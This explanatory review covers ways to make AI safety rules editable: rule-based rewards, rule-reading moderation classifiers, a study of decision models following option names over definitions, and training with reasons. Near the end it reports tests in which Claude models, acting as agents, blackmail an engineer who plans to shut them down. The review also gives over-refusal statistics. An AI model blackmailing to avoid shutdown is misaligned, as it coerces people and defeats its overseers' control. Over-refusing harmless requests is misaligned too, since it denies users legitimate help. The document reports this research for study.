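A computer chooses the weights from replies that the written rules have already ranked. If the rules rank reply A above reply B, the loss for the pair is

max(0, 1 + total reward of B − total reward of A)

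so the computer adjusts the weights until A leads by at least one point. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The ranked replies came from a language model, and people had to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for the grader.

If OpenAI decided that refusals should no longer include an apology, the estimates for "contains a short apology" would still be valid. Engineers would change the ranking, recalculate the weights and retrain the chatbot, without needing new labels. A rule about something that no existing statement covers, such as giving a helpline in the user's own country, would require a new statement and probably some labelled examples to check the grader.

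In the human evaluation, three models responded to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal. The last column is F1, an average of the other two scores that is high only when both are high.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
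| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-based model clearly did better than the one trained on human safety preferences. The rule-based model's lead in F1 over the helpfulness-only model is within the uncertainty, though it produced less unsafe content. The evaluators were researchers on the team, but they didn't know which model had written each reply.

Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, which made the chatbot safer and reduced over-refusals by 10%. This was the closest they came to changing a rule after training and measuring how much work it took to adapt. The method depends heavily on the grader. The smallest language model they tried judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest.

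### Classifiers that read the rule

Even with rule-based rewards, a new rule takes effect only after the chatbot has more training. A classifier that reads the rule each time it judges a message can apply a new one immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models of this kind. A developer supplies a written rule and the content to be judged, and the model reasons in text before giving a verdict. For instance, a video game forum could use a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and rewrite it if the model flagged too many jokes.

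An ordinary moderation classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a rule, and has to infer the boundary without being given the rule itself. If the rule changes, people have to relabel the examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier, because the labels record the rule's output but not the facts it was applied to.

A model can read a rule and still apply it badly. The table gives results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the test with several rules, a model got credit for a piece of content only if it judged that content correctly under every rule it was given. ToxicChat is a public set of messages to a chatbot.

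| Model | All verdicts right, several rules | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 76.7% |

The scores in the middle column understate how accurate the models are on each rule. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five rules would get all five right only 47% of the time. The improvement over gpt-oss-120b shows that the extra training helped, but the table doesn't show how ordinary classifiers compare, because every model in it reads the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

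Such models are also slow and use a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out the relevant messages and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. The classifier can keep recognising biology when the rule about which biology to block changes. The eye-scan system divided the work in a similar way, with one network mapping the scan and another choosing the referral.

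Models that apply written rules still need labels from people. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts under written rules, and a company that writes a new rule needs some human verdicts to check how well the model applies it. Those verdicts may be more lenient than the same people's factual answers would imply, as they were with the dress codes.

Other systems let users change different parts of the decision. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request choose which categories to block, such as violence or leaked data, and set a sensitivity threshold between 0 and 1. This is enough when a company wants to add a known category or when mistakes become more or less serious, but a threshold can't redefine what counts as violence. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with more than 80 types of risk and also accepts narrower, broader or entirely new rules. Its training data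 pair content with different rules and label it according to each one, so a model can't do well by learning one fixed boundary.

Developers already rely on this flexibility. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model to check what programmers type before it reaches an AI coding agent. Its only setting is an editable text file containing the rule.

### Decisions that follow an option's name

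Editing the rule is useful only if the model follows the new text. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) shows that some small decision models rely on the names of the options instead. These models take an input, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option rather than generating text. Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 for tasks such as moderation and routing, introduced the format, and open versions soon followed.

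Each option has a short name and a written definition. A company might call an option "escalate" and define it as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund". The definition is supposed to contain the whole rule, and the name is supposed to be only a tag.

To test this, the researchers created PolicyBench, a set of artificial customer support tickets. They wrote seven rules about six features of a ticket and stated them only in the definitions. A program worked out the correct answers from the features. Half of the answers were "escalate" and half were "hold". The researchers then changed the names but not what the definitions said. LAYA-TD, LAYA-EN and VON are open decision models, while Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary language model that the researchers used to score the options.

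| Model | "Escalate" and "hold" | A and B | Names swapped | Definitions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 56.9% |
| LAYA-EN | 79.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 90.9% | 83.5% | 50.0% |

Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised LAYA-TD's accuracy by 15 points. The meaningful names seem to have made its answers depend less on the ticket. With them, its answer matched the one it would give for an empty ticket 63% of the time, compared with 52% for A and B. Swapping the two names made LAYA-TD more accurate than it was with the right names, but lowered LAYA-EN's accuracy almost to chance. Azizi and colleagues think the direction of a name's effect depends on the rule.

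On everyday tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the names are informative. LAYA-TD scored 84.9% on these tasks with names and definitions, 85.6% with names alone and 79.7% with A and B in place of the names. When the researchers attached each definition to the wrong name, the model's accuracy dropped to 13.6% because it followed the names. A developer who tested the model only on such tasks, with matching names and definitions, could not tell that it ignored the definitions.

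The cause was a small difference in the code. LAYA puts the name in front of each definition before the text reaches the model, while VON passes on only the definition and uses the name to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues tested the effect of this difference without retraining any of the models. When they removed the names from the input of three LAYA models, the effect disappeared, and LAYA-TD scored 89.1% on PolicyBench whatever the options were called. When they added names to VON's input, it became sensitive to them, and its accuracy on the everyday tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when names and definitions conflicted.

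This is strong evidence about the cause, because the same change worked in both directions. It also counts against an earlier explanation, that the effect came from the part of a decision model that restricts its output to the listed options. Qwen2.5-7B has no such part and showed a similar effect.

The researchers suggest a test in which a developer asks the model the same question twice, with the same definitions but different names, and compares the probabilities to see whether the names affect the decision. If the probabilities are identical, the names have no effect, and the definitions have to contain everything the model needs. The test doesn't require correct answers or access to the model's code. It can't show that the model is good, because a model that always gives the same answer would pass.

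When the rule is in the definitions, the simplest remedy is to call the options A and B. Telling LAYA-TD to ignore the names raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points. If the names have to stay, a developer can ask each question with both sets of names and send the tickets where the answers differ to a person. The answers agreed on 81% of tickets, and LAYA-TD was right on 89.2% of those. Its confidence was a poor way to find its mistakes, because in the everyday tasks with conflicting names it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

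VON, which ignored the names, also largely ignored negation. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, which reverses the correct answers, the probabilities from all the decision models hardly changed. VON's accuracy fell from 74% to 26%.

The study didn't include Jev, whose code is private, or gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning and may be less vulnerable. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers instead of scoring the options, changing the names to A and B raised its accuracy only from 93.0% to 95.1%, but swapping the names still lowered it to 79.3%. So a company that changes what "escalate" means but keeps the word should check whether the decisions change as intended.

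### Training with reasons

A rule can also come with an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that followed. They trained copies of the same models on different parts, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones for each copy. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest's safe prompts and on a set of malicious requests.

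| Safety replies in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming what was requested | 80% | 5% |

Adding reasons after a stock refusal didn't help models answer harmless requests that look harmful, but removing the stock refusal did, although it also led to a few more harmful answers. The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the reply to the end also increased the share of these harmless requests answered, from 39% to 60%. A likely explanation is that a model writes its reply in order. If refusals always start with the same apology, the model's first words commit it to refusing or answering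 before it has written anything about what makes the request harmful.

The replies that contain only reasons are close to property labels. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" describes the request and obviously doesn't apply to a balloon, whereas "I can't help with that" could follow any request.

Anthropic has made explanations central to its training. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. The new version keeps some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations affect Claude's behaviour. They used fictional situations in which Claude acts as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

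Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant always behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but it now explained its choices in ethical terms. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3%.

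In another dataset, users described ethical dilemmas they faced themselves, and the assistant, which wasn't in such a situation, gave thoughtful advice based on the constitution. Training on this dataset gave the same improvement with 3 million tokens (pieces of words), about a 28th as much text as the largest set of stories. The model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour than models trained on the stories. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%, so the subject of the conversations wasn't enough on its own.

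Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the fiction wasn't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training only on good behaviour in the tested situations can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on stories like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

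The experiments are good evidence that correct actions alone make weak training data, but it is less clear what the reasons contributed. The extra instruction asked the assistant to reflect, be honest and defer to people, so it may have improved the replies in several ways. The researchers also don't fully understand why some of their methods work. In Kim and Kim's study, reasons didn't help when they followed a stock refusal, so the form of the reply can matter as much as whether it contains an explanation.

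Neither study changed the rules after training. A model that had learned why it shouldn't help counterfeiters might recognise a new kind of forgery that no rule mentions. But if Anthropic reversed a principle in Claude's constitution, it would presumably have to retrain the model, whereas a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard would only have to edit the rule.
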